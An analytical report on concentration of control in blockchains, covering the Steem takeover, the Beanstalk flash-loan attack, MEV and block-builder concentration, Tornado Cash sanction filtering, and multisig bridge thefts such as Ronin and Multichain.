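Steemit Inc., which launched the network, still held coins it had mined at the launch and had promised not to vote with them. By early 2020 these coins made up about 20 percent of the supply. In February 2020 Justin Sun, the founder of the rival network Tron, bought the company. *How Hard is Takeover in DPoS Blockchains?* (Li, Palanisamy and colleagues) notes that Sun had made no such promise.

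About ten days later, the witnesses installed software that ignored twelve kinds of transaction from five of the company's accounts, including votes, transfers and withdrawals. Their *Steem Consensus Witness Statement* described this as a temporary, reversible measure to preserve the status quo, but gave no end date. In the comments, some users thanked the witnesses for protecting the network, while others asked who would invest in a coin that twenty people could take away. One witness, Tim Cliff, said he supported the goal but would not run the software.

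Sun couldn't vote with his frozen coins, so he needed other people's. On 2 March the exchanges Binance, Huobi and Poloniex staked more than 42 million STEEM, according to The Block's *Tron takeover?*, and used the votes to support his candidates. The coins were largely customer deposits. Within an hour, new witnesses held all 20 elected seats, and they promptly removed the freeze. The Steemit team called the freeze "criminal and illegal" and promised to return control to the community in four to six weeks.

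Binance's chief executive, Changpeng Zhao, said he had approved the operation in advance because he thought it was a routine upgrade, and that Binance had not been paid. Binance and Huobi denied taking bribes and withdrew their votes, according to The Block's *Justin Sun stands by TRON's decision to overturn community governance rule* (2020). Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, called the event a "de facto bribe attack", meaning that the exchanges had offered coin holders convenience and taken their votes in return. Staked STEEM takes 13 weeks to withdraw, so the exchanges had also locked up their customers' money. The Steemit team proposed an emergency change to shorten the wait to between one and three days.

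The election rules made the takeover easier. Each holder could vote for up to 30 candidates, and each vote counted with the holder's full weight. Since there were only 20 elected seats, a bloc with slightly more coins than its opponents could win all of them. On Tron, holders have to divide their coins among the candidates they support. Under that rule, a bloc needs more than *k*/21 of the votes to guarantee itself *k* of 20 seats, so 17 seats would take about 81 percent of the votes instead of just over 50. The losing side could then have kept the four seats it needed to block changes.

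Low turnout further reduces the share of coins needed for a majority. *Characterizing Coin-Based Voting Governance in DPoS Blockchains* (Li, Xu and Duan, 2023) found that almost half of the coins on three networks of this type had never been used to vote in a committee election. At that level of turnout, slightly more than a quarter of all coins is a majority of the votes.

After the exchanges withdrew, Sun and the old witnesses fought for seats for more than two weeks. At times each side held half the seats, so neither could change the rules. On 20 March, many of the old witnesses and their supporters moved to Hive, a copy of the blockchain that left out the coins Sun had bought. Hive also gave no coins to people who had voted for his witnesses.

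Steem's new witnesses then used the same power against their opponents. They issued their own *Steem Consensus Witness Statement*, which described a new restriction on some accounts as temporary and necessary for security. In May they removed about $5 million of STEEM from 65 accounts, many of which belonged to people who had left for Hive. An unknown person redirected the coins to another exchange and asked it to return them to their owners.

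*Blockchain Takeovers in Web 3.0* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed the votes and balances on Steem and Hive up to March 2021. Hive was more concentrated than Steem had been before the takeover, but less concentrated than Steem was after it. The two networks should produce the same number of blocks a day, but Steem missed about 360 more than Hive.

Both sides in this dispute treated control of 17 seats as permission to interfere with other people's property. The old witnesses did so first. They had good reason to fear Sun's votes, but they blocked his transfers and withdrawals as well. Their supporters argued that he could otherwise have moved the coins to new accounts and voted from there. Users who objected could copy the ledger and leave, which limited what the winner gained.

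A similar dispute on EOS ended differently. In December 2021 Block.one, the company that had launched the network, planned to transfer about 6 percent of all coins to another company. EOS's elected producers blocked Block.one from controlling the coins, and no takeover followed. Li, Palanisamy and colleagues attribute this to EOS's greater resistance to takeovers. But Block.one's smaller holding may be enough to explain the outcome, and it had no exchanges voting on its side.

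### Beanstalk: a majority for one transaction

Beanstalk was an Ethereum application that issued a stablecoin, a token meant to stay at one dollar. People who deposited tokens in it voted on its rules. In April 2022 an attacker obtained a majority of those votes with a *flash loan*, which is borrowed and repaid within a single transaction. The lender needs no collateral because Ethereum cancels the whole transaction if the repayment fails. *The Decentralized Financial Crisis* (2020) had already described how to take over a different application in this way.

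Under Beanstalk's emergency procedure, a proposal could take effect after 24 hours if two thirds of the votes supported it. The attacker submitted a proposal that looked like a donation to Ukraine but contained hidden instructions, according to *The Vulnerable Nature of Decentralized Governance in DeFi* (2023). After 24 hours, the attacker borrowed about $1 billion and acquired roughly 80 percent of the voting power. In the same transaction, the attacker approved the proposal, drained Beanstalk of $182 million, repaid the loan and kept the rest.

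*Balancing Security and Liquidity* (2025) explains that Beanstalk required proposals to wait but let newly acquired tokens vote at once. Steem similarly delayed withdrawals by 13 weeks but not votes, so the exchanges could vote with their customers' coins immediately and only the customers had to wait. Ethereum makes new stake wait in a queue before it can vote, so nobody can borrow a majority for a few hours.

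### Why large chains have escaped

The supply of rentable computing power explains much of the difference between small and large proof-of-work chains. In February 2020, NiceHash offered computing power equal to about 0.5 percent of Bitcoin's total and 2 percent of Ethereum's, but 70 times Expanse's. Price was less of an obstacle. *Exploring the Attack Surface of Blockchain* (2019) put the cost of a one-hour attack at $486,000 for Bitcoin and $347,000 for Ethereum. Bitcoin carried several transactions worth around $1 billion each that year, so an attack at that price could have been very profitable if anyone had been able to rent the machines. Moroz and colleagues think transactions this large may take place only between parties who have other reasons to trust each other, or between two wallets with the same owner.

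Owners of mining machines have a reason not to attack the network that pays them, because a fall in the coin's price would reduce the value of their equipment. The deterrent is much weaker on a small chain that uses the same algorithm as a large one, because owners can move their machines back to the large chain afterwards. In early 2020 the largest Bitcoin pool could have supplied more than three times the entire computing power of Bitcoin Cash. Even so, Bitcoin Cash is not on Moroz and colleagues' list of attacked networks. Exchanges usually know who their customers are, so the threat of prosecution may have protected it.

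Small groups have held majorities on the large chains. In February 2020, four pools had more than half of Bitcoin's computing power, and two had 54 percent of Ethereum's. A single Bitcoin pool, GHash.IO, passed 51 percent in 2014. Its miners threatened to leave, and it promised to stay below 40 percent. After a hacker stole $40 million of bitcoin from Binance in 2019, the exchange's chief executive considered asking large pools to reverse the theft, then dropped the idea. These groups could have attacked and chose not to, but they might choose differently if their incentives changed. Moroz and colleagues describe a miner who bets on a fall in the coin's price and so profits from damaging its own network.

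The clean record of large proof-of-stake networks is also short. Ethereum has used proof of stake for a little over four years. Even if the chance of a majority attack were 10 percent a year, there would be about a 64 percent chance of seeing none in that time, so the clean record does not show that the network is safe.

It also covers only attacks that are easy to see, such as double-spends, which replace blocks and leave a victim who complains. Validators with a majority of stake can censor transactions or reorder trades for profit without being slashed, and this is much harder to notice.

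## Have validators and block builders acted as a cartel?

A *cartel* is a group of parties that coordinate to act as one for their own gain. Parties can also behave alike without coordinating, because they respond to the same incentive or obey the same law, and users may not notice the difference. Ethereum and Solana have had open agreements to share transactions or income, similar behavior driven by self-interest, and one large episode of compliance with the law, but neither provides a clear case of validators agreeing to shut out their rivals.

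### One trade and its profit

*Maximal extractable value* (MEV) is the profit available from choosing, ordering or excluding transactions in a block. A common way to earn it is the *sandwich attack*, in which a trader buys just before someone else's purchase and sells just after it.

Many trades on Ethereum go through trading pools, programs that hold two currencies and set the price by a formula. In a common design, the product of the two amounts must stay the same, leaving fees aside. Suppose a pool holds 1,000 ETH and 2 million digital dollars, and a user spends $100,000 on ETH. With no attacker, the user gets 47.62 ETH.

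| Step | ETH in pool | Dollars in pool |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000.00 | 2,000,000 |
| Attacker buys 24.39 ETH for $50,000 | 975.61 | 2,050,000 |
| User buys 45.38 ETH for $100,000 | 930.23 | 2,150,000 |
| Attacker sells 24.39 ETH for $54,932 | 954.62 | 2,095,068 |

The attacker makes $4,932 before fees, and the user gets 4.7 percent less ETH. Users can set a minimum amount they will accept, so this attack works only if the user has set a minimum low enough to allow that loss.

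Some MEV does users no direct harm. For example, a trader who buys ETH in one pool and sells it at a higher price in another brings the two prices closer together.

### From the user to the validator

To carry out a sandwich, the attacker has to see the user's order early and get three transactions into the right sequence. The validator that proposes the block has the final say over the sequence, but most validators sell that job. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Order Flow Exclusivity and Value Extraction Mechanisms*, describe the usual chain:

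1. A user sends a transaction, either to the public waiting area (the *mempool*) or through a private channel.
2. A *searcher*, a trader who looks for MEV, arranges transactions into a bundle and offers a builder payment for including it.
3. A *block builder* combines bundles and other transactions into a block and bids for a validator to propose it.
4. A *relay* checks the builders' blocks and passes the validator the highest bid, along with a short summary of the block called the header.
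5. The validator signs the header without seeing the transactions, and the relay then releases the whole block.

The validator signs the block without seeing its contents, because otherwise it could copy the searchers' trades. In the example, the searcher might pay the builder $4,500 of its profit, and the builder might bid $4,400 of that. Most of the money goes to the validator, though it neither found the trade nor built the block. This system, *proposer-builder separation*, runs on software called MEV-Boost and produced more than 92.5 percent of Ethereum's blocks as of December 2025.

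### Why Ethereum separated the two jobs

Ethereum's researchers feared that validators who were better at extracting MEV would earn more, stake more and eventually dominate. Bahrani, Garimidi and Roughgarden (2024), in *Centralization in Block Building and Proposer-Builder Separation*, calculated how far this could go. In their model a block is worth μᵢ*r* to validator *i*, where *r* is a base reward and μᵢ measures the validator's skill. Each validator chooses how much to stake, and every coin staked costs the same. In equilibrium, validator *i* has a share of the stake equal to

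*x*ᵢ = 1 − τ/μᵢ,

where τ is a single number that makes the shares add up to 1. Validators with μᵢ below τ stake nothing.

If the best validator has a skill of 1 and ten rivals each have 0.9, the best validator gets 17.4 percent of the stake and each rival gets 8.3 percent. With only one such rival, the best validator gets 53 percent. Skill therefore leads to an oligopoly rather than a monopoly, because each extra coin adds less to a large validator's share than to a small one's.

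If validators reinvest their rewards over many rounds, the most skilled one ends up with nearly all the stake, although this takes much longer if the runner-up is almost as good. Roşu and Saleh found that compounding leaves shares of the stake unchanged on average, but they assumed that everyone earns the same from a block.

Selling blocks to competing builders is meant to restore that equality. Bahrani and colleagues proved that it narrows the gap between validators if builders compete closely, but that it can fail if a few blocks are worth far more than the rest. The winning builder only has to outbid the runner-up, so on a very valuable block it may keep a lot of money that a skilled validator could have earned by building the block itself.

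Separation has probably helped small validators, but it moved the concentration to the builders. A builder who bids 0.001 ETH too little earns nothing from that block, so small advantages can produce large market shares.

### Who builds the blocks

| Period | Builders' shares of Ethereum's blocks |
|---|---|
| Late 2022 | No builder above 20 percent |
| September 2024 | Titan and Beaverbuild, 87.7 percent together |
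| November 2025 to April 2026 | Titan 47.7 percent, three operators of BuilderNet 24.5 percent together, Quasar 15.0 percent |

The 2022 and 2024 figures come from Zhang and colleagues, and the most recent from *No Place to Hide* (Heimbach, Solmaz and colleagues, 2026). If BuilderNet counts as one party, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index for block building is a little over 0.31, about what it would be with three equal-sized builders. The index for stake was about 0.08 in February 2026.

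Builders on BNB Smart Chain are even more concentrated. According to *MEV in Binance Builder* (2026), the builder 48Club had 46.57 percent of the market and seven of its eight rivals together had less than 13 percent, which leaves at least 40 percent for the eighth. The network also publishes an official whitelist of builders, so a newcomer needs permission to compete.

Relays are concentrated as well. In 2023, two Ethereum relays, Ultra Sound Money and Agnostic, served more than 60 percent of validators, according to The Block's *Ethereum's OFAC-compliant blocks fall to 27%*. A planned upgrade would let validators receive bids without relays.

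Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the builders' concentration to *exclusive order flow*, transactions that only one builder or a few builders receive. They examined 5.2 million blocks from September 2023 to August 2025 and grouped trades by the program they called. For each group, they compared each builder's share of the payments with its share of blocks, because a builder with half the market will get about half of everyone's payments without any special arrangement. They identified 75 exclusive flows, which supplied 71 percent of builders' trading revenue.

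Searchers prefer builders that win often, and builders need good searchers to win, so it is hard for a new builder to start. Exclusive flow seems to have helped Titan and Beaverbuild pull ahead between October 2023 and October 2024. After that, the two builders' market shares no longer followed their exclusive income from day to day, which Zhang and colleagues take as a sign that the builders no longer depended on that income.

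That conclusion is weaker than the finding about revenue, because a builder that wins more blocks automatically collects more payments, and a correlation between the two can't show which caused the other. Exclusivity also doesn't always lead to dominance. One arbitrage program sent 97.4 percent of its payments to a builder called "I can haz block?", which stayed small.

Exclusive deals are not cartels in the usual sense, because they are agreements between a supplier and a customer. Competition authorities still sometimes object to them. Titan and Beaverbuild each had their own suppliers and bid against each other.

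BuilderNet comes closer to a cartel. Flashbots (which created MEV-Boost), Beaverbuild and the software company Nethermind launched it to share transactions inside secure hardware that is supposed to keep even the operators from reading them. Its stated purpose was to make building less centralised, but Zhang and colleagues point out that it also removes competition among its members, who can maximise their profits without bidding against one another. They also found that its transactions were nearly the same as Beaverbuild's, so it mostly took over an existing market share.

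BuilderNet is therefore an open agreement among competitors. It would harm validators only if it lowered the bids they receive, which Zhang and colleagues did not measure. BuilderNet builds about a quarter of the blocks, so it still has to outbid Titan.

### The Tornado Cash sanctions

Tornado Cash is a set of programs on Ethereum that hides the link between sender and recipient. Users deposit fixed amounts into a shared fund and later use a secret key to withdraw them to a different account. North Korean hackers used it to launder part of the proceeds of a theft worth more than $600 million. On 8 August 2022 the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the US Treasury's sanctions agency, prohibited Americans from using it.

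Flashbots, which ran the largest relay at the time, began filtering out the sanctioned transactions. After Ethereum switched to proof of stake in September, many validators connected to Flashbots' relay, and some other relays adopted similar rules.

If a fraction *f* of blocks leaves out a transaction and the others accept it, the transaction waits an average of 12/(1 − *f*) seconds instead of 12. The table applies this formula to the share of blocks that came through filtering relays.

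| Date | Share of blocks from filtering relays | Average wait, calculated |
|---|---|---|
| Soon after the switch | at least 23 percent | 16 seconds |
| 14 October 2022 | over 51 percent | 24 seconds |
| 21 November 2022 | 79 percent | 57 seconds |
| 14 February 2023 | 49 percent | 24 seconds |
| Later in 2023 | 27 percent | 16 seconds |

The earliest figure is from The Block's *At least 23% of Ethereum blocks are complying with US sanctions*, which reported that none of the 19,436 blocks from Flashbots' relay contained a Tornado Cash transaction. The October figure is from Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Over 51% of blocks validated on the Ethereum chain are censored*. CoinDesk (2023) reported the peak and the February figure, and The Block reported the fall to 27 percent.

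The actual delay averaged about 85 percent, which is what the formula gives if 46 percent of blocks are filtered. A 2022 survey of defences against MEV, also titled *SoK*, similarly concluded that the sanctions delayed transactions but did not exclude them.

Filtering was also incomplete. *Ethereum's Proposer-Builder Separation* (2023) found that every relay that promised to comply with OFAC sanctions let some sanctioned transactions through, though far fewer than the other relays did. Until 8 November 2022, Flashbots' relay was the only one of the complying group that had let none through. OFAC then updated its list, and Flashbots' relay accepted newly sanctioned transactions too.

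The validators that used these relays still voted for other validators' blocks that contained sanctioned transactions, so such a transaction only had to wait for a proposer that would include it. If validators with a majority of the stake had refused to vote for blocks with Tornado Cash transactions, they could have kept the transactions out permanently. The relay users' votes for these blocks are probably the best evidence against a cartel, because a cartel would have had to punish the validators that included the transactions.

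Large block builders began to exclude Tornado Cash transactions after a US court made the law clearer by upholding the sanctions in August 2023. *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found this, according to Cryptonewz's *Did Sanctioning Tornado Cash Work?* (2024). The share of blocks that contained such transactions still rose over time, but the study found that a shrinking number of parties were processing them.

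Liberty Street Economics' *How Censorship Resistant Are Decentralized Systems?* (2025), which summarizes part of that study, examines the ten largest block proposers. Each proposer's approach to the sanctions changed little through December 2023, when the data end. The two largest, which together proposed about 40 percent of blocks, continued to accept Tornado Cash transactions. From August 2023, one builder, Titan, built nearly all of their blocks containing these transactions. Those blocks paid 15 to 23 percent less than others, and the summary concludes that the two proposers valued censorship resistance for its own sake.

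This inference is doubtful. A validator that connects to every relay and accepts the highest bid will sometimes accept a block with a Tornado Cash transaction, even if its operator has no view on censorship. The lower payments may mean only that Titan tended to win when less MEV was available. Showing that proposers gave up money would require the competing bids for the same slot.

American relays and builders filtered transactions to obey the law. Many validators outside the United States had no such duty, and probably chose Flashbots' relay independently because it paid well. They could stop using it by changing a setting, and by 2023 most had connected to relays that did not filter.

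The sanctions seem to have done more damage by scaring off users than by delaying transactions. *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (2025) tracked deposits and withdrawals on three networks until June 2025. Activity dropped sharply after the sanctions, the funds for large deposits emptied first, and use did not recover to its earlier level after OFAC lifted the sanctions in March 2025. An extra wait of less than a minute is unlikely to explain these changes.

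### Delayed proposals

A validator can often earn more by proposing its block late, because block builders' bids rise as new transactions arrive. If it waits too long, the other validators will vote against the block and it will earn nothing. Researchers call this trade-off a *timing game*.

Suppose the best bid is 0.040 ETH at the start of the slot and rises by 0.004 ETH a second, reaching 0.048 ETH after two seconds. If the bid is the validator's only income from the block, waiting those two seconds raises its expected income as long as the delay adds less than about 17 percentage points to the risk of losing the block (1 − 0.040/0.048).

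Validators who propose late are each acting in their own interest, though this looks coordinated when many do it. A late proposer mostly takes income from the next one, which has less time to collect transactions. If everyone waits two seconds, each block again covers 12 seconds of transactions, so nobody gains and more blocks arrive too late. A cartel would want to prevent this, because validators as a group would do better by agreeing to propose on time, but each one gains by waiting.

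Timing games may still favour large operators, which propose blocks often enough to learn how long they can safely wait. They also favour validators in good locations. *Geographical Centralization Resilience in Ethereum's Block-Building Paradigms* (Yang, Öz and colleagues, 2026) models validators that can move between regions, using real data on internet delays. In the simulations, validators moved closer to the sources of transactions and to other validators, whether they built their own blocks or bought them. Most of Ethereum's validators are already in the United States and Europe. The model treats validators as independent, so it shows how they could end up in the same places without any agreement. It does not measure how much of the actual clustering comes from timing games.

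### Consecutive blocks

A party that controls two blocks in a row can do things that are impossible with one. It can keep a rival's trade out of the first block, for example, and make the same trade itself in the second.

Grandjean and colleagues counted long runs of blocks for Lido, but Lido's separate operators would have to coordinate to exploit them. The counts therefore show that the operators had an opportunity, but not whether they used it.

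Builders have more opportunities to control consecutive blocks. If auctions were independent, Titan's 47.7 percent share would give it both blocks in about 23 percent of consecutive pairs, or some 1,600 pairs a day. But Titan can't count on winning the second auction unless it is prepared to overpay. Pai and Resnick (2024), in *Centralization in Attester-Proposer Separation*, discuss plans to sell block-proposal rights in advance, which would remove this uncertainty. They expect the strongest builder to value those rights most and buy all of them.

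Heimbach and colleagues did find many sandwich attacks on Ethereum spread over several blocks. These made up 40 to 47 percent of the sandwiches on transactions sent through private channels in both periods when attackers were active. But the attackers do not seem to have controlled the blocks. They placed their trades far from the victim's, a median of 58 transactions before it and 131 after it, probably because they couldn't control their trades' exact position. No builder's blocks contained a clearly disproportionate number of the attacks.

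### Pooled income

A validator with 32 of the 43.8 million staked ETH proposes blocks in only about two of the year's roughly 2.6 million slots. MEV varies greatly from block to block, so the validator might wait decades for a valuable block. Staking pools solve this by sharing MEV among their members. An operator with 1 percent of the stake proposes about 26,000 blocks a year, so it has much less need to share.

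Pooling income is an agreement, and cartels have used it to remove their members' incentive to cheat, but its main purpose in staking is insurance. Each operator can still accept the highest bid for its own block, and sharing the income does not determine which transactions it includes. Pooling would become a means of collusion if a pool paid operators only when they followed its orders about the contents of blocks. Danny Ryan warned of this in a 2022 essay, but pooled income alone is not evidence that this is happening.

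### Private channels on Solana and Ethereum

Solana has no public mempool. Users' transactions go to "leaders", the validators due to propose the next blocks. Jito, a company that makes validator software for Solana, created a partial substitute for the mempool. Its relay held transactions for up to 200 milliseconds, and searchers could see them and then pay to have their own bundles included.

Jito closed this feed in March 2024, citing harm to users, shortly after sandwich attacks had reached about 125,000 a day. Heimbach and colleagues identified 28.0 million sandwiches on Solana between July 2023 and June 2026, which earned 8,631 automated traders about $345 million after fees. Each period in the table except the first starts with an intervention. "Over-represented" validators had at least 1.5 times as many sandwiches in their blocks as expected from the number of blocks they produced.

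| Period starting | Event | Sandwiches a day | Share in over-represented validators' blocks | Share spread over several blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Jito's feed is open | 9,000 | 50% | 39% |
| March 2024 | Jito closes the feed | 28,000 | 7% | 13% |
| June 2024 | Solana Foundation removes validators from its delegation programme | 46,000 | 16% | 15% |
| February 2025 | Staking pool Marinade blocks validators | 26,000 | 9% | 79% |
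| October 2025 | Jito's staking pool drops validators | 20,000 | 2% | 96% |

Validators chose whether to connect to Jito's feed. In the first period, 282 validators were over-represented in attacks, while 1,022 had less than half the expected number. By the last period, only eight were over-represented.

The record supports an agreement between each participating validator and Jito, but not one among the validators themselves. Competition lawyers would ask whether this was a "hub-and-spoke" arrangement, in which rivals coordinate through a common supplier, but such an arrangement requires the rivals to know about and rely on each other's participation. The simpler explanation is that each validator joined because the searchers' payments raised its income.

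Penalties on validators did not stop the attacks. In recent data, the victims are concentrated among users of a few trading applications. Users of one, Axiom, made up 41.4 percent of victims in the second quarter of 2025. Between then and June 2026, they were victims at least 13 times as often as expected from their share of trades, or roughly half that after Heimbach and colleagues excluded attacks with several possible victims. Axiom asked Jito for protection on 98.5 percent of the affected transactions, but that protection covers only attacks within a Jito bundle, and most attackers seem to have used other routes.

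This could mean that someone is leaking Axiom's transactions, but the application's users also trade obscure tokens, which are easier to sandwich. Heimbach and colleagues could not separate the two explanations.

Private channels on Ethereum have leaked on a much smaller scale. Heimbach and colleagues found 30,607 sandwiches on transactions that had never entered the public mempool. Seven automated traders carried them out, and similarities in their code suggest one party controls all seven. About 63 percent of the victims' transactions had gone through an *order-flow auction*, a service that shows private transactions to searchers and returns part of the resulting profit to the user.

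A searcher who watches two of these services can undo some of their protection. MEV-Share discloses only part of each transaction, with a scrambled identifier. MEVBlocker mixes real transactions with decoys. A searcher who scrambles the identifiers in MEVBlocker's feed and matches them to those in MEV-Share's can tell which transactions are real and combine what the two feeds disclose. Another service, Blink, shows approved searchers the full transaction and trusts them not to abuse it. This evidence shows who could have seen the trades, but not who used the information. It points to one persistent attacker rather than a cartel of builders.

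### When would it pay to exclude others?

The simplest way to exclude a transaction is to pay builders to leave it out. The user pays the fee once, when a block includes the transaction, but the briber has to outbid that fee in every block that leaves it out. If the fee is $10, keeping the transaction out for an hour takes 300 blocks and costs the briber at least $3,000.

A few large builders make such a bribe easier to organise. Still, if Titan, Quasar and all of BuilderNet, with 87.2 percent of blocks between them, agreed to exclude a transaction, it would wait about 94 seconds on average. That delay could be worth a lot to someone trying to stop a rival's bid in an auction about to close, but it would only be a nuisance for most payments. *Accountable Transaction Inclusion Lists* (2026) argues more generally that no single party can delay a transaction for long while control over blocks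 rotates among independent parties.

In a *feather fork*, a group threatens other validators instead of paying them. It announces that it won't build on any block containing a certain transaction, so the others may leave that transaction out to avoid losing their blocks. On Ethereum, this works poorly for a group with less than half of the stake, because the other validators can outvote it. Validators did not go this far in the Tornado Cash episode.

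In theory, excluding validators would be more profitable than excluding transactions. *Rational Censorship Attack* (Yeo and Zhang, 2025) describes a way to do it without bribes. Someone posts a program on the blockchain through which validators can join a coalition and declare their stake. Once the coalition has more than a set threshold of the stake, which must be at least half, its members ignore everyone else's blocks and votes. Each member then earns rewards in proportion to its share of the coalition's stake. If the coalition has 60 percent of all stake, a member with 6 percent earns 10 percent of the rewards.

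Yeo and Zhang proved that joining the coalition and declaring one's stake truthfully is an equilibrium, because validators who stay out risk being excluded. They assume that no validator has more than 1 − *t* of the stake, and that validators join in a random order that nobody knows in advance. The coalition must also exclude few enough validators that the public doesn't notice and the currency's price doesn't collapse.

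*A contribution to the critique of blockchain censorship* (Jiang, Yeo and Wen, August 2026) shows that this last condition can make the attack unattractive to the largest stakers, called whales to distinguish them from the rest, called minnows. The coalition has to be large to stay unnoticed, so its members gain little, but a whale that joins too late loses everything.

Suppose one large validator has 30 percent of the stake and 70 small ones have 1 percent each. A coalition needs half of the stake, and validators join it in random order.

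- If there is no minimum number of members, the whale's expected share of the rewards is about 37 percent, so the attack is profitable for it.
- If the coalition needs at least 64 of the 71 validators, the whale gets in with a probability of 64/71. It then earns 0.30/0.93 of the rewards, or 32 percent. Its expected share is 29 percent, slightly less than it earns by behaving honestly.

Jiang and colleagues ran simulations with real stake data and a threshold of one half. On Ethereum, which they divide into 10,040 parties, whales lost on average when the coalition needed more than 5,781 members, or 58 percent of the parties. On Solana, whales lost on average when it needed more than 425 of 1,397, or 30 percent. Jiang and colleagues conclude that some concentration of stake may protect a network against this attack, since minnows would struggle to reach the threshold without the whales.

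This protection depends heavily on the random order. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that a whale has no risk of exclusion if it starts the coalition or pays to join early. Their list of Ethereum's ten largest stakers leaves out Bitmine, which had about 12 percent of the stake by August 2026. A few whales could also contact one another, which the model does not allow.

No coalition like this has appeared on Ethereum or Solana. That counts against Yeo and Zhang's prediction that rational validators would join one, but it doesn't show that whales' reluctance is the reason. There are at least two other explanations on Ethereum.

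Exclusion would be obvious there, because the ledger records which validators' votes are missing. Even a small excluded group would notice within minutes and could publish the evidence. The coalition would therefore have to include nearly every validator, so its members would have almost nothing to gain.

Ethereum's rewards also favour a coalition less than the model assumes. The protocol reduces the reward for voting when fewer validators' votes are counted, so a coalition that excluded others would lose income at first and gain only after the excluded validators had left the network. Because issuance grows with the square root of total stake, a coalition with 60 percent of the stake would then earn 1/√0.6, or 1.29, times its previous issuance, instead of the 1.67 times it would earn if the total reward were fixed. Its MEV income could still rise to 1.67 times its previous level, so the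 temptation is larger when MEV makes up more of validators' income.

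## How many parties really held the keys in small signing committees?

Ethereum has hundreds of thousands of validators, but many crypto systems let a small committee of signers control large sums. These committees have between five and a few dozen members, which makes them closer in size to a treaty body.

Many small signing committees guard *bridges*, which let people use a coin from one blockchain on another. A bridge locks the coin on its home chain and issues a substitute on the other, and anyone who returns the substitute can collect the original. Neither chain can read the other's ledger, so the signers have to confirm that each deposit or withdrawal is genuine. In a k-of-n scheme, a thief who obtains *k* signatures can therefore empty the bridge.

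### Ronin's fifth signature

Ronin is a blockchain that the game company Sky Mavis built for its game Axie Infinity. In early 2022 nine validators approved withdrawals from its bridge, and any five of them were enough. Sky Mavis ran four. Axie DAO, an organisation of people who hold the game's tokens, ran another. Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022) and a later post-mortem, Ronin's *Back to Building* (2022), give the sequence of events:

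1. In November 2021 Sky Mavis was struggling with heavy traffic and asked Axie DAO to help it distribute free transactions. Axie DAO gave Sky Mavis permission to sign various transactions on its behalf.
2. The arrangement ended in December 2021, but nobody withdrew the permission.
3. An attacker deceived a Sky Mavis employee, got into the company's systems and gained control of its four validators. The old permission supplied Axie DAO's signature.
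4. On 23 March 2022 the attacker used the five signatures to make two withdrawals of 173,600 ETH and 25.5 million digital dollars in total, worth roughly $625 million according to Blockworks' *Sky Mavis' Ronin Network Bridge Exploited for Over $625M*.
5. On 29 March a user complained that he could not withdraw 5,000 ETH, and Sky Mavis discovered the theft. It had no proper system for monitoring large withdrawals.

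The FBI attributed the theft to the Lazarus Group, a North Korean hacking organisation.

On paper, a withdrawal needed at least two parties, since Sky Mavis was one key short of approving it alone. The forgotten permission reduced the number of parties to one, but it did not let Sky Mavis block withdrawals. Blocking took five refusals, and Axie DAO could still have signed without Sky Mavis.

Sky Mavis said it had chosen a threshold of five because some validators kept falling behind the chain. With five of nine, withdrawals could continue while four validators were behind. After the theft, the company raised the threshold to eight. This made another theft harder, but it also let any two validators stop all withdrawals, so a company with four of the nine could have done so alone.

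Ronin called the small number of validators the root cause and planned to expand to 21, then to more than 100. That explanation seems incomplete, because if Sky Mavis had run ten of 21 validators and had permission to sign for an eleventh, an attacker would still have needed to break into only one company. If nine unconnected owners had each run one of the nine validators, the attacker would have needed five separate break-ins.

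Binance led a $150 million funding round in Sky Mavis, which promised to repay users with that money and its own funds. Sky Mavis planned to reopen the bridge on 28 June, three months after the theft.

### Harmony and Multichain

Harmony, another blockchain, lost about $100 million from its Horizon bridge in June 2022 (Kharif and Shukla, 2022, *Hackers just stole $100 million in crypto from Harmony's Horizon bridge*). The bridge required signatures from only two of its five signers, according to the security firm Halborn. Even if five unconnected people had held the keys, a thief would have needed to steal only two.

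Harmony stored the keys itself. In a statement quoted by Security Affairs, the company said it had encrypted them twice and that no single machine had access to more than one unencrypted key. This protected the bridge if one machine was compromised, but an attacker who got far enough into the company could still collect two keys. Harmony announced the theft more than 14 hours after the first funds moved, according to Rekt's *Harmony Bridge*.

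Multichain's bridge used *multi-party computation*, a technique that splits one signing key into shares on separate computers, called nodes. If enough nodes cooperate, they can produce a signature without assembling the whole key. On the ledger, it looks like an ordinary signature, so outsiders could not tell how many shares existed or who held them, and had to rely on Multichain's description.

*Fantom Foundation Ltd v Multichain Foundation Ltd and another* (Mohamed Faizal, 2024), a Singapore High Court judgment, records one customer's claim that the terms of use described the nodes as "incapable of one-person control". Multichain did not take part in the case, so the judgment mostly relies on the customer's account. But Multichain's team publicly confirmed the main point, which is that all the node servers ran under the personal cloud account of its chief executive, known as Zhaojun, according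 to Blockworks' *Multichain*.

Chinese police detained Zhaojun, Multichain's CEO, on 21 May 2023 and confiscated his computers, phones and hardware wallets. His family got into the cloud account with information from his home computer and gave Multichain's engineers limited access for repairs. The bridge stayed open for almost seven more weeks. On 6 and 7 July someone moved about $130 million out of it. On 9 and 10 July Zhaojun's sister moved another $107 million to wallets she controlled, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Multichain finally confirms their CEO was arrested in China*. The team said she was trying to protect the money. Police arrested her on 13 July.

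It is still unclear who made the first transfer. The team called it "abnormal" and blamed an unknown party, but Blockworks' report attributed it to Zhaojun and his sister. The analysis firm Chainalysis suspected an inside job.

The arrest of one person left the Multichain team unable to run the bridge, or even to take down its own website, while others could still move the money. If the nodes had been independent, the arrest should have removed only one share of the key. Customers were left holding substitutes for coins that were gone. The substitutes held by the customer in the Singapore case fell in value by about 95 percent, from $61,830 on 6 July to $3,209 by 18 September. Mohamed Faizal awarded the customer the difference, as well as $2.1 million for coins it had lent to the bridge in April.

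### The rsETH theft of April 2026

KelpDAO issues rsETH, a token backed by staked ether. Its bridge used LayerZero, a system for sending messages between blockchains that lets each application choose its verifiers and how many must confirm a message. KelpDAO had once required two verifiers to agree but later reduced this to one, which the company LayerZero Labs operated.

On 18 April 2026 attackers fed that verifier false information. It confirmed a transfer that had never happened, and the bridge released 116,500 rsETH, worth about $292 million, according to LayerZero Labs' *KelpDAO Incident Report* (2026). The security firms CrowdStrike and Mandiant attributed the attack to North Korea.

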